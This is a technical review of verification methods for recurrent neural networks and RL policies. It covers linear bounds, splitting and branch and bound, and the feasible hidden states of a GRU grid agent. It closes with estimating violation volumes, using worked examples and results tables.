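The upper and lower planes, together with the four sides of the rectangle, enclose a solid like a box with a slanted top and bottom. DeepPrism, the verifier of Lin, Chen and colleagues, uses a new criterion to choose the planes, minimising a weighted sum of two terms, one for the solid's volume and one for its surface area. The volume is easy to calculate because the average gap between two planes over a rectangle equals the gap at its centre. For the product sigmoid(v)·w of the previous section, the rectangle has an area of 8, so the tilted planes enclose a volume of 8 × 0.762 ≈ 6.1 and the flat ones 8 × 1.762 ≈ 14.1.

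This volume measures how loose the bounds on one product are. Marzari and Marchesini want a different volume, the share of hidden states that lead to a forbidden action. A smaller solid makes a certificate more likely, but its size does not measure how many violations there are.

The main change Lin and colleagues make to PROVER's method is to add a term for surface area, which penalises steep planes. A plausible reason this helps is that slopes multiply as a bound travels back through the steps, so steep planes magnify any error that comes before them. Lin and colleagues also fit both planes in one linear program, whereas PROVER uses two. The planes share no coefficients or constraints, however, so solving for them separately would give equally good planes. Their volume objective is already present in effect in PROVER, because minimising PROVER's sum of distances amounts to minimising the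 gap at the average of the sampled points, which is close to the centre.

The MNIST results, at a radius of 0.012, show the share of images each verifier certified and its running time in seconds. RNN-Guard, an earlier method, combines intervals with zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and a sum of independent noise terms.

| Width | Layers | Slices | DeepPrism | PROVER | RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
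| 32 | 1 | 4 | 83% (1.79) | 45% (1.47) | 40% (5.84) |
| 64 | 1 | 4 | 88% (3.15) | 81% (2.84) | 53% (11.60) |
| 128 | 1 | 4 | 93% (6.18) | 86% (5.46) | 62% (22.84) |
| 32 | 2 | 4 | 68% (3.57) | 49% (3.02) | 25% (11.83) |
| 32 | 3 | 4 | 59% (5.25) | 25% (4.56) | 20% (17.71) |
| 32 | 1 | 7 | 53% (3.03) | 14% (2.70) | 7% (10.89) |

All three verifiers certify more images as the network gets wider, but fewer as the images are split into more slices. DeepPrism goes from 83% to 93% when the width quadruples, but drops to 53% when the same images are split into 7 slices instead of 4. Each row is a separately trained network, so part of the drop could be a real loss of robustness.

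DeepPrism's lead over PROVER is less general than it appears in the table, which compares it with PROVER without its second stage. When both verifiers combine several planes per product, Lin and colleagues find that DeepPrism has only a slight advantage and takes longer. On two spoken-word datasets, the single-plane versions never differed by more than three percentage points.

How one divides the rectangle can matter more. For a two-layer network with 4 slices and a radius of 0.020, DeepPrism certified 20% of images with PROVER's four triangles and 54% with four smaller rectangles, in about 22 seconds either way. With sixteen rectangles, it certified 64% in 38 seconds. These divisions only supply more candidate planes, so the number of linear programs grows in proportion to the number of pieces.

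### What the running time depends on

The operation count in the previous section grows with the cube of the width and the square of the number of steps, but DeepPrism's measured times grow much more slowly. Quadrupling the width multiplies the time by 3.5, and going from 4 slices to 7 multiplies it by 1.7. The number of products that need planes grows at close to this rate, since it is proportional to both width and length. The matrix multiplications are probably too small to matter at these sizes. By the formula, a vanilla network with a width of 128 and 4 steps needs about 13 million multiplications, which a modern GPU performs in a fraction of a second. The cubic term should eventually dominate, but none of these networks is wide enough to show it.

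The running time of PROVER with its second stage grows similarly, taking 14.5, 27.0 and 52.4 seconds at widths of 32, 64 and 128. It also depends on the number of labels, because PROVER has to prove a separate margin against each wrong label, so a speech network with 35 possible words needs 34 proofs. Ryou and colleagues found that a much larger network for recognising physical activities was faster to verify than their speech networks because it had only six labels.

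### Splitting an unstable neuron

Better planes reduce the error of each unit but cannot remove it. Refinement removes it for a ReLU unit by treating the two sides of zero as separate cases. If the property holds in both cases, it holds overall.

In the three-unit network, the only source of error was p₁ = ReLU(x₁), with x₁ between −1 and 1. If x₁ is at least 0, then p₁ equals x₁, the two occurrences of x₁ cancel, and the output is 1 + x₂, which is at most 1.5. If x₁ is at most 0, then p₁ is 0 and the output is x₁ + 1 + x₂, which is also at most 1.5. Splitting on the sign of x₁ therefore replaces the bound of 2 with the exact maximum of 1.5.

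The second case works only if the verifier enforces x₁ ≤ 0. If it set p₁ to 0 but let x₁ range up to 1, it would get a bound of 2.5, worse than before. Here the condition shortens the interval of one input. In a real network it restricts a combination of many inputs, and verifiers commonly handle it with a Lagrange multiplier. Since x₁ ≤ 0 in this case, subtracting βx₁ from the upper bound for any β ≥ 0 never lowers it, so the bound remains valid. With β = 1 the x₁ terms cancel, which leaves 1 + x₂ and a maximum of 1.5, even if x₁ then ranges over its whole original interval.

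Lin and Hong apply splitting to recurrent networks. When the linear bounds fail to certify an input, their method splits an unstable neuron at some time step into two cases and recomputes the intervals of all later steps in each. If a case still fails, the method splits another neuron within it. Splitting at an early step helps because it tightens the intervals at every later step.

It is difficult to choose which neurons to split. A network with 64 units that runs for 32 steps has 2,048 places where a ReLU could be unstable. Lin and Hong rank the unstable ones with SHAP, which assigns each part of a model a share of its output, here the score of the correct label. They keep the five highest-ranked and split them in chronological order. Splitting all five in every case takes up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 splits, which is also the limit they set.

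They tested vanilla networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, feeding in each image as a sequence of 8 to 32 steps. For each of 50 images, they raised the radius by 0.001 at a time until the linear bounds failed, then checked whether refinement could certify the image at that radius. The following table shows how many images refinement certified for networks with 64 units, where the linear bounds eventually failed on all 50.

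| Activation | 8 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 32 | 26 | 12 | 12 |
| tanh | 30 | 15 | 11 | 4 |

A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error as the sequence grows. On pen strokes with 45 steps, refinement recovered at most 16 of 50 samples in any configuration. Width had a less regular effect. For tanh networks at 12 steps, the number recovered fell steadily from 34 with 16 units to 11 with 128, but for ReLU networks it was highest at 64 units.

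A recovered image is also a modest gain, because it means only that refinement certified the first radius at which the linear bounds failed. The certified radius therefore grew by at least 0.001, but the number of recovered images does not measure how much further the radius could grow.

Lin and Hong extended the test to small LSTMs on MNIST. With 8 units, refinement recovered 38 of the 49 images that failed at 2 steps, but only 15 of 50 at 7 steps. Zero is not a special splitting point for sigmoid and tanh, so the method searches for the point that minimises the total area between the new pairs of lines. Both halves of the function are still curved after a split, so no finite number of splits makes the lines exact.

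For ReLU networks, splitting every unstable neuron would determine whether the property holds, but the number of cases can double with each one. A hundred unstable neurons could require 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. In practice, a verifier stops splitting a case as soon as its bounds prove the property, so many problems need far fewer. Lin and Hong's limit keeps the computation manageable, but a failure after 31 splits doesn't show whether the property holds.

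### Branch and bound for products

Branch and bound repeatedly splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. Most work on it has concerned ReLU networks. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended it to other functions, including the products in an LSTM. The paper's method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN.

Gates complicate splitting in two ways. First, the best place to split depends on the function and the interval. GenBaB therefore precomputes a table of good splitting points for a fine grid of possible intervals. This took about 13 minutes for an LSTM and has to be done only once per network. Second, one quantity can feed several nonlinear functions. An entry of the cell state goes into both a tanh and the next step's product with the forget gate, so splitting its interval tightens the planes for both.

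GenBaB chooses what to split by estimating the improvement from each candidate. Repeating the full back-substitution for every candidate would be too slow, so it reuses the linear bounds on the hidden quantities in terms of the inputs that it computed during the first attempt. These bounds let it go straight from the affected unit back to the inputs.

Splitting brought only small gains on LSTMs. On the PROVER paper's MNIST network with 7 slices and 32 units, PROVER certified 63 of 100 images at a radius of 0.01. α,β-CROWN certified 82 without splitting and 84 with it. PROVER therefore missed at least 21 robust images, most of which could be certified with better linear bounds alone. An attack showed that no sound verifier could certify more than 98.

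Shi and colleagues also trained two LSTMs on CIFAR-10 with 4 input patches, and kept only images that basic linear bounds had failed to certify and the attack had failed to misclassify. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, splitting raised the number certified from 16 to 20 of 100 with 32 units, and from 9 to 14 with 64. It is unknown whether the LSTMs are robust on the remaining images, at least 80 in each test. Splitting helped more on a feed-forward network with four layers of 100 sine units, where it raised the number certified from 4 to 60.

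A larger time limit would help with some of these, but the number of cases remains the obstacle. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) likewise describes the number of unstable neurons as what makes complete verification infeasible for larger networks.

### The largest networks with certificates

The widest recurrent network in these studies comes from one of the older ones, in which Ryou and colleagues certified some inputs of an LSTM with four layers of 256 units. The LSTM recognises activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. Lin, Chen and colleagues tested widths up to 128, as did Lin and Hong, and Shi and colleagues used LSTMs with up to 64 units. The longest sequences are in the tests on film reviews, where linear bounds cover 64 steps of an LSTM or GRU.

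State-space models such as Mamba are built for much longer sequences, but Xie and Alanwar could complete CROWN on only 5 of 30 Mamba cases. Interval arithmetic is more practical for these models because the recurrence adds no error once the ranges of its coefficients are known. Context length had little effect on the looseness of the interval bounds, which changed by a factor of between 0.69 and 1.06 across ten such models as the context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens (words or word pieces). But the bounds were very loose at every length. For small perturbations, the margin they guaranteed shrank 508 to 178,000 times as fast as the network's gradients imply.

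Training can reduce this problem. Xie and Alanwar trained small minGRU-type models with a penalty based on interval bounds that hold however many times a passage is repeated before the review. The models classified about 84% of reviews correctly. For 72% of reviews, the certificate covered every number of repetitions and every allowed synonym replacement. The computation needed for such a certificate does not depend on the number of repetitions. But these models also have only two layers of width 64, and with a cap on how long they could retain information, they kept no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 further words.

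The grid agent's widest GRU has 12 units, which is small compared with most of these networks, so its width is not an obstacle to computing linear bounds on its output.

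## Feasible hidden states of a trained policy

A robustness certificate starts from a known hidden state and lets each input move by up to ρ. This is a sensible model of noise in a recording, but a poor one for the grid agent. For any single decision, we can fix the agent's observation exactly, but we don't know which route it took to get there, so its hidden state is uncertain.

A larger ρ would not cover this uncertainty. Two routes to the same cell can differ in length and at every step, so one is not a small perturbation of the other. The agent's moves also determine what it observes next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish methods that check a single decision from methods that check a whole trajectory. They point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still fail over a long run, because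 errors compound. The check on the grid agent concerns a single decision, but the hidden states it should cover depend on every earlier move the agent could have made.

### The box and the feasible set

The hidden state of the agent's GRU always lies in the box H = [−1, 1]ᵈ, whatever the weights are. The feasible hidden states, H\*, are the ones that some real history produces. To define them, let F be the update rule of the trained network, so that hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where oₜ is the observation at step t. For a cell s of the grid,

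H\*(s) = { hₜ₋₁ : some collision-free route reaches s at step t, and F computes hₜ₋₁ from the observations along it }

The policy violates the property in s if some h in H\*(s) gives f(h, o) ≤ 0, where f is the margin and o is the observation in s. Marzari and Marchesini define the problem for a fixed observation instead of a fixed cell. Several cells can give the same observation, so the feasible set for an observation is the union of H\*(s) over those cells. For collisions, this difference affects only the rates, because cells with the same observation have obstacles on the same sides.

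If the agent always followed its trained policy from the top-left corner and every move worked as intended, there would be only one history, and H\*(s) would be empty for every cell off that route. Marzari and Marchesini want a larger set that includes histories with poor moves. They interpret the violation rate as the likelihood of a bad action when the agent reaches a cell through an arbitrary feasible history, for instance after noise has pushed it off its usual route. The rate therefore does not measure how often the trained agent collides in normal operation.

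### Combinations that no history produces

In the three-unit network from the section on linear bounds, a verifier that uses a box includes hidden states that cannot occur. After the first input x₁, which lies between −1 and 1, the first two hidden entries are p₁ = ReLU(x₁) and q₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 1). The box around them is [0, 1] × [0, 2], but the pairs that can occur form a bent line from (0, 0) up to (0, 1) and then diagonally to (1, 2).

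Suppose the margin is q₁ − p₁ + x₂ and we fix the second observation at x₂ = 0.25. On the bent line, q₁ − p₁ is never negative, so the margin is at least 0.25 and the policy is safe. In the box, the margin is zero or less wherever p₁ ≥ q₁ + 0.25, a triangle that covers 14% of the box. The margin is lowest at the impossible pair from the earlier example, p₁ = 1 and q₁ = 0. Marzari and Marchesini call such hidden states spurious. A verifier that searches the box falsely reports a violation here.

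Back-substitution to x₁ avoided this problem earlier, but it cannot do so when the starting point is a box of hidden states. The bound is still valid, but it also covers spurious states.

### How many violations are false alarms

Marzari and Marchesini tested their grid agents by drawing a million hidden states uniformly from H and recording how often the policy chose the forbidden action. They then repeated the test using only the states that a learned feasibility oracle accepted.

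| Grid | Hidden width | Violation rate in the whole box | Share of the box judged feasible | Violation rate among states judged feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | 23.87% | 12.7% | 1.42% |
| 8×8 | 8 | 21.24% | 11.0% | 13.37% |
| 16×16 | 12 | 4.94% | 12.7% | 0.79% |

On the 4×4 grid, violations make up 23.87% of the box, but violations among states judged feasible make up only about 0.18% (12.7% of 1.42%). If the oracle is right, more than 99% of the violations in the box are spurious, compared with about 93% for the 8×8 grid and 98% for the 16×16 grid.

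The naive violation rates are too high by a factor of 17 on the smallest grid, 1.6 on the middle one and 6 on the largest, so no constant correction would fix them. They also reverse the order of the 4×4 and 8×8 policies. Over the whole box, the 8×8 policies have a slightly lower violation rate than the 4×4 policies, but among states judged feasible their rate is about nine times as high.

The oracle alone accounts for the difference between the two rates, so the result depends on how well it recognises feasible states.

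### Exact and learned feasibility oracles

A feasibility oracle takes a cell s and a hidden state h and returns 1 if h can arise in s and 0 otherwise. On a small grid, we could build one by brute force, listing every sequence of moves up to some length, running the network along each, and storing the resulting hidden state with the cell where the sequence ends.

A larger environment makes this harder, regardless of the network's width. There are more situations to check, since a 4×4 grid has 16 cells and a 16×16 grid has 256. Histories also get longer, because moving between opposite corners takes at least 6 moves on a 4×4 grid, 14 on an 8×8 grid and 30 on a 16×16 grid. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With four actions, there are about a million possible sequences over 10 steps and about 10¹⁸ over 30.

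These numbers are upper limits, because walls and obstacles rule out many sequences, and routes with identical observations lead to the same hidden state. But the number of routes grows steeply with grid size even if the agent only moves right or down. An empty 4×4 grid has 20 such routes to the goal, an 8×8 grid has 3,432 and a 16×16 grid has about 155 million. An agent that can also move left or up has many more, and their number is unlimited unless something ends the episode.

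Marzari and Marchesini used an exact oracle only on the 4×4 grid, and their paper does not describe how they built it. For all three grids, they trained a classifier to approximate an exact oracle. They recorded which hidden states occurred in which cells while the agent learned to navigate, using a form of exploration that favours varied actions. The classifier is a small feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained it on 80% of the recorded data and tested it on the rest. It requires the agent's true cell, which the simulator provides but the agent never sees.

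To check a cell, the method samples hidden states uniformly from H, keeps those that the classifier accepts for that cell, and runs the policy on them with the cell's observation. The violation rate is the share of accepted states that lead to the forbidden action. The classifier can add spurious violations by wrongly accepting states, or hide real ones by wrongly rejecting them.

There is some evidence that the classifier works. On the 4×4 grid, exact volume computation gave a violation rate of 1.44% with the exact oracle and 1.43% with the learned one. Three classifiers trained from different random starting weights also gave nearly the same results, but this is weaker evidence because gaps in the recorded data could affect all three.

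The classifier's test accuracy was 99.97%, 99.99% and 98.36% on the three grids, from smallest to largest, but these figures are probably poor evidence of its accuracy on uniform samples. A classifier needs infeasible examples as well as feasible ones, and the paper does not explain where the infeasible ones came from. They are very unlikely to have been uniform samples from H. The 4×4 classifier accepts 12.7% of such samples, and each acceptance would have counted as an error, so it could reach 99.97% accuracy only if uniform samples made up less than 0.3% of the test data. The infeasible examples may have been real hidden states paired with the wrong cell. If so, the classifier learned to match real hidden states to cells, and its output for a vector that belongs to no cell is an extrapolation.

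The network's weights also change during training, so a hidden state recorded from an early version may be impossible for the final one. Replaying the recorded routes through the final network would solve this, but the paper does not mention doing this. Marzari and Marchesini do acknowledge that their results depend on how much of the feasible set the training histories cover.

### Finitely many points have no volume

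The zero volume of H\* is also a conceptual problem, which better data would not remove. The grid agent has finitely many possible histories of any given length, and each produces one hidden state, so H\* is finite if episodes have a maximum length and countable if they do not. The violating set is part of H\*, so it also has zero volume, however badly the policy behaves. An exact oracle would reject a uniform sample from H with probability 1.

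Marzari and Marchesini describe H\* as a lower-dimensional manifold inside H, which would also have zero volume, but they do not discuss what this means for their definition. Continuous observations can give H\* a positive volume, though not always. In the three-unit network, x₁ varies continuously but traces only a line in the plane of p₁ and q₁. Marzari and Marchesini's method is designed for discrete observations, for which H\* always has zero volume.

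A classifier that accepts 11% to 13% of the box must therefore accept a much larger set than H\*. If the oracle for the 16×16 grid accepted a hidden state only when each of its 12 entries was within 0.1 of the same entry in some recorded state, each recorded state would cover at most 10⁻¹² of the box. Covering 12.7% of the box would then take at least 127 billion recorded states. The classifier must be generalising far beyond the recorded states. This may be justified, but nobody explicitly chose how far it should generalise.

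To get a meaningful volume, we have to replace H\* with a thicker set or measure it in another way, and this choice affects the answer. In the three-unit network with the second observation fixed at −0.5, the policy violates the property whenever q₁ − p₁ is at most 0.5. This condition holds for half of the box, a quarter of the possible values of x₁, and 21% of the bent line measured by length. If x₁ can only be −1, 0 or 1, it holds for one of the three resulting points.

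One remedy is to put a small cube of fixed size around every feasible point. If the cubes are too small to overlap or cross the border of the violating region, the share of their volume that violates the property equals the share of points that do, which is easier to compute by counting the points. With larger cubes, the result depends on their size. Another option is to divide H into cells and count those that contain a feasible point, but splitting the range of each entry into ten intervals gives 10¹² cells for a hidden width of 12.

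One could also give each history a probability, for example by assuming that the agent sometimes moves at random. The violation rate is then the probability that a history ends in a bad action. This rate is well defined for any number of points, and one can estimate it without an oracle by running the agent along random routes. However, the result depends on the assumed probabilities. Marzari and Marchesini recommend direct enumeration when there are few feasible histories.

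### Other ways to describe reachable states

Several older and newer methods describe what a recurrent network can reach without training a classifier. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, unroll the network for a fixed number of steps and translate it, together with its environment, into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit y = ReLU(z), with z between l < 0 and u > 0, needs one variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

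y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

These constraints force y to equal z when δ = 1 and 0 when δ = 0. Further constraints describe how the environment responds to each action. Any solution is therefore a complete run of the agent, and no spurious hidden state can occur. In a test on a pendulum-balancing agent, the method found a run in which the agent starts with the pendulum upright and pushes it the same way three times in a row until it leans too far.

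The method requires the environment to follow linear rules, so Akintunde and colleagues approximated the pendulum with a ReLU network, and the guarantee applies to this approximation. Solving time also depends heavily on the encoding. For one property over 8 steps, the solver took 693 seconds when the encoding transformed all inputs at the start, and 0.7 seconds when it passed each input along unchanged until the network used it.

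Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, define the set of hidden states at each step in terms of the set at the previous step, which needs fewer variables than copying the network for every step. They also propose a check that covers any number of steps. It collects every action the agent could take anywhere in a safe region and tests whether each one keeps the system inside the region from every state in it. The check is sound, but it would fail for the grid agent. The agent has to move right somewhere, so the check would also consider a move to the right in a cell with an obstacle on that side. The paper reports no experiments with either method.

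*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) represents the reachable set as a hybrid zonotope. In an ordinary zonotope, the coefficient of each noise term can be anything from −1 to 1. In a hybrid zonotope, some coefficients can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations can link the coefficients. With N two-valued coefficients, a single hybrid zonotope can describe up to 2ᴺ separate pieces. Each unstable neuron adds one two-valued coefficient, four ordinary coefficients and three equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of unstable neurons. Checking whether the set contains an unsafe state can still take exponential time, because it again requires solving a mixed-integer program.

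Zhang and Xu keep track of which hidden states came from the same initial state, which rules out the spurious combinations that a box allows. Their method can also work backwards from an unsafe region to all the initial states that lead there. In their example, the exact set after five steps has 9 unstable neurons. A user can limit how many of these the method treats exactly, but this makes the resulting set larger.

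*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) represents the possible hidden states of a recurrent network as separate star sets. A star set is a centre plus a weighted sum of vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. It remains exact under matrix multiplication and the addition of a new input, but an unstable neuron can split it in two. In the worst case, a layer of width d produces 2ᵀᵈ sets of hidden states after T steps, or about 10¹⁰⁸ for 12 ReLU units and 30 steps. Actual growth varies widely. On a small speaker-recognition network, 10 of 25 inputs still had a single output set after 20 steps, while one went from 3 sets at 5 steps to 4,181 at 20, growing by a factor of about 1.6 per step.

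These star sets are exact for a network on its own, where each input can take any value in its range regardless of the others. An agent's next observation depends on its last action, so an exact star set can still contain hidden states that no real history produces.

The same limitation applies to the method in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020). It uses invariants, which are bounds that hold at the start and after every step. In the paper's simplest example, a single ReLU unit adds each input, between −3 and 3, to its previous value. The stored value is 0 at step 1 and grows by at most 3 per step, so it is at most 3(t − 1) at step t, and the output after five steps is at most 15. The method never has to unroll the network, and one query over 180 steps took 2.5 seconds, while the tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished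 after 24 hours.

The drawback is that each memory unit gets a separate interval, so the result is again a box. Jacoby and colleagues note that this box can include values that are impossible at the given time. Their bounds also widen in proportion to time, while the range of real values usually does not. The hidden-state entries of a GRU never leave [−1, 1], so bounds of this form would soon be wider than H itself and provide no information.

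Jacoby and colleagues report proving 1,919 of 2,850 robustness queries, with the rest inconclusive, but there is some doubt about their tool. It certified a small network on all 25 test inputs, whereas Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. The two groups tested slightly different properties, since Jacoby and colleagues compared the correct label only with the runner-up. However, the tool still certified every input when Tran and colleagues raised the perturbation radius from 0.01 to 1, which suggests an error in the software.

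Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, replace the continuous memory with a finite one. They insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1, which allows at most 3ᴮ different memories. They then simulate the agent and record which memory follows which. This gives a finite-state controller, a table of the action probabilities and the next memory for each situation. Combined with a known model of the environment, the controller forms a Markov chain, and standard software can compute the exact probability that it reaches its goal without a collision.

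This approach has no zero-volume problem, because it computes a probability over finitely many combinations of memory and environment state. Marzari and Marchesini object that discretisation scales exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state. But the maximum number of memory states, 3ᴮ, depends on the size B of the compressed state, and the controller needs only those that occur in simulation. Carr and colleagues needed 16 on a 25×25 grid and 9 in an environment with 160,000 states. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee applies to the extracted controller. The original network can behave differently wherever rounding merges two hidden states that the network treats differently.

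| Method | Includes the environment | Largest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | Yes, with linear rules | 16 ReLU units, 8 steps | Yes or no, with a counterexample |
| Hybrid zonotopes | Yes, as a second recurrent network | 12 ReLU units in total, 5 steps | Reachable set, exact or enlarged |
| Star sets (exact version) | No | One small ReLU layer, 20 steps | Yes or no, with all counterexamples |
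| Invariants | No | Up to 8 memory units per layer, 20 steps | Yes or "unknown" |
| Extracted controller | Yes, as a full model | 160,000 environment states | Probability, for the controller only |

The exact methods for the network itself all rely on ReLU, whose graph is two straight pieces. The gate functions in the grid agent's GRU are curved, so mixed-integer programs, star sets and hybrid zonotopes could only enclose its reachable states in a larger set, which might again include states the GRU cannot reach.

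## The volume of the violating set

Once we know which hidden states are feasible, we can single out the ones that lead to a bad action. For a fixed observation o, Marzari and Marchesini call this set Γ:

Γ = { h in H\* : f(h, o) ≤ 0 }

Here H\* is the set of feasible hidden states and f is the margin. #RNN-Verification is the problem of computing the volume of Γ. The # sign marks counting problems, in which the task is to count the solutions rather than decide whether one exists.

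Marzari and Marchesini adapted the problem from an earlier one for feed-forward networks. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) starts with a network, a condition on its inputs, and a condition that marks an output as bad. The task is to count the inputs that meet the first condition and produce a bad output. Dividing this count by the number of inputs that meet the first condition gives the violation rate. In the paper's example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and any negative output is bad. With inputs in steps of 0.01, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs. Of these, 8,951 produce a negative output, so the violation rate is 87.7%. For continuous inputs, the rate is a ratio of volumes instead of counts.

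A recurrent policy has two inputs at each step, the previous hidden state and the current observation. If we fix the observation, only the hidden state varies, and an ordinary feed-forward network maps it to the Q-values. We don't need to unroll the recurrent network, because h already summarises the past. The main difference from the earlier problem is the domain, which is usually a box for a feed-forward network. Here the domain is H\*, which can have any shape, and we can check whether a state belongs to it only by querying an oracle.

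### Three rates for the same set

Suppose the hidden state has two entries, h₁ and h₂, each between 0 and 1, so that H is the unit square. The policy picks the forbidden action whenever h₁ + h₂ is at least 1.5. These states form a triangle in the top right corner with two sides of length 0.5 and an area of 0.125. Suppose also that only states in the right half of the square, where h₁ is at least 0.5, are feasible. This half contains the whole triangle.

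The violating set then makes up 12.5% of H but 25% of H\*. Neither figure is necessarily the probability that the policy picks the forbidden action when it runs, since that depends on how often each hidden state occurs. Suppose h₂ is below 0.5 nine times out of ten, and hidden states are uniformly distributed within each half of H\*, lower and upper. The lower half contains no violations, and the triangle fills half of the upper one, so the probability of a violation is 0.1 × 50% = 5%. If h₂ were above 0.5 nine times out of ten, it would be 45%. The probability is only guaranteed to equal the violating set's share of H\* if hidden states are uniformly distributed over H\*.

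Marzari and Marchesini conflate these quantities. They define the rate as the volume of Γ relative to H and equate it with the probability that the policy misbehaves. But the rates they report are shares of the hidden states that their learned oracle accepts, so they are relative to H\*. For the agent on the 8×8 grid, the reported rate of 13.37% would be about 1.5% relative to H.

The difference affects their error guarantee, which applies to the volume relative to H. For the 8×8 grid, they give a maximum error of 1.05 percentage points with 99% confidence, yet the reported 13.37% is almost 12 points above the estimated share of H. The guarantee makes sense only if one reads both the estimate and the true value as shares of H\*.

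Treating a share of H\* as a probability is a separate problem, and it matters in practice. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 25 feed-forward agents to cross a grid with obstacles, using noisy readings of their position. Each agent took about 120,000 actions in testing and none collided, yet a verifier found that between 0.05% and 0.09% of the inputs it analysed led to a collision. The analysed inputs all describe situations with an obstacle nearby, which is true of only some of the actions in a test run. Even so, if a tenth of the actions had come from uniformly distributed inputs of this kind, each agent would have collided about 6 to 11 times. The agents hardly ever reached the violating inputs on their own, but when they were started close to them, the collision rate rose to between 1.1% and 2.1%.

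Failures can be frequent even when the violating set has a small volume, if the policy keeps returning to that set. The violation rate therefore describes the network relative to a chosen reference set. Predicting behaviour from it also requires a distribution over hidden states.

### From linear bounds to a volume

The linear bounds of the earlier sections apply to any box of inputs, and here the inputs are hidden states. For a given box, they provide a lower and an upper bound on the margin, and there are three possible outcomes:

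1. If the lower bound is positive, every state in the box is safe.
2. If the upper bound is zero or less, every state in the box is a violation.
3. Otherwise the box is undecided, and the method splits it and bounds each part again.

At any stage, the total volume of the violating boxes is a lower bound on the volume of the violating region. Adding the volume of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

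For an example on the unit square, we use a network with one ReLU unit, r = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), and the margin 0.5 − r. The margin is negative when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.5, so the true violating share is 12.5% if we ignore feasibility for now. On the whole square, the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, and the parallel lines bound the margin between −0.5 and 1. The square is undecided because these bounds lie on both sides of zero.

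We now divide it into a 4×4 grid of cells with sides of 0.25. (These are cells of the hidden state space, not of the agent's maze.) In the top right cell, h₁ + h₂ is at least 1.5, so the whole cell is a violation. In the cells directly to its left and directly below it, the sum ranges from 1.25 to 1.75 and the margin from −0.25 to 0.25, so both are undecided. The other 13 cells count as safe. Three of them touch the line h₁ + h₂ = 1.5 at one corner, where the margin is exactly 0, but a single point has no area. The violating share is therefore at least 1/16, or 6.25%, and at most 3/16, or 18.75%.

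Smaller cells narrow the range:

| Division of the square | Violating cells | Undecided cells | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1 | 2 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 8×8 | 6 | 4 | 9.375% | 15.625% |
| 16×16 | 28 | 8 | 10.94% | 14.06% |
| 64×64 | 496 | 32 | 12.11% | 12.89% |

Halving the sides of the cells halves the gap between the bounds. Only undecided boxes have to be split, so the method does not need to check every cell. It starts from the whole square, divides each undecided box into four, and reaches the last row after checking 129 boxes, compared with 4,096 cells in the full division. The number of undecided boxes still doubles at every stage here, and it can grow much faster when the hidden state has more entries.

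In this example, the bounds on the cells near the line are exact. For a trained network they are usually looser, so more boxes are undecided at first. Splitting the boxes fixes this because a smaller box contains less of the boundary and brings the two lines of each unit closer together.

The method needs adjusting for the grid agent, because the agent's margin involves the highest of several Q-values. One can compare the forbidden action with each permitted action in turn instead of bounding the maximum directly. A box is a violation if the forbidden action scores at least as high as every permitted action throughout the box, and it is safe if any single permitted action scores higher than the forbidden one throughout the box.

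### Adding feasibility and probability

Γ contains only feasible states, so a box counts towards it only if every state in the box is both feasible and a violation. A learned oracle is a neural network, so linear bounds on its score can show that it accepts or rejects an entire box. A box that it rejects entirely needs no further work, even if the policy's behaviour there is undecided.

The rate relative to H\* also depends on the volume of H\*, which has its own bounds. If the volume of Γ lies between a and b, and that of H\* between c and d, the rate lies between a/d and b/c. In the example where only the right half of the square is feasible, the boundary of H\* runs along the edges of the cells, so c and d are both 0.5. The 4×4 division then gives a rate between 12.5% and 37.5%, a range that contains the true value of 25%.

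*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses the same kind of ratio for inputs restricted to part of a box. Its method also covers non-uniform distributions, and #DNN-Verification is the uniform case. For a non-uniform distribution, the only change is to add up the probabilities of the boxes instead of their volumes. In the earlier example where h₂ is below 0.5 nine times out of ten, each of the four feasible cells in the upper half has a probability of 2.5%. One of them is a violation and two are undecided, so the probability of a violation is between 2.5% and 7.5%. The true value is 5%.

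Boetius and colleagues use CROWN to compute linear bounds for each box, and split the most probable undecided boxes first. They prove that the lower and upper bounds converge to the true probability, provided the margin is exactly zero with probability zero. Otherwise, a ReLU network could have a flat region of positive volume where the margin is 0, and the method might never decide that region. The proof also requires the method to keep shortening every side of every undecided box. The splitting rule that worked best in their experiments estimates how much each possible split would improve the bounds, but it does not guarantee that every side keeps getting shorter. Splitting the longest side at every k-th split restores the guarantee with similar performance.

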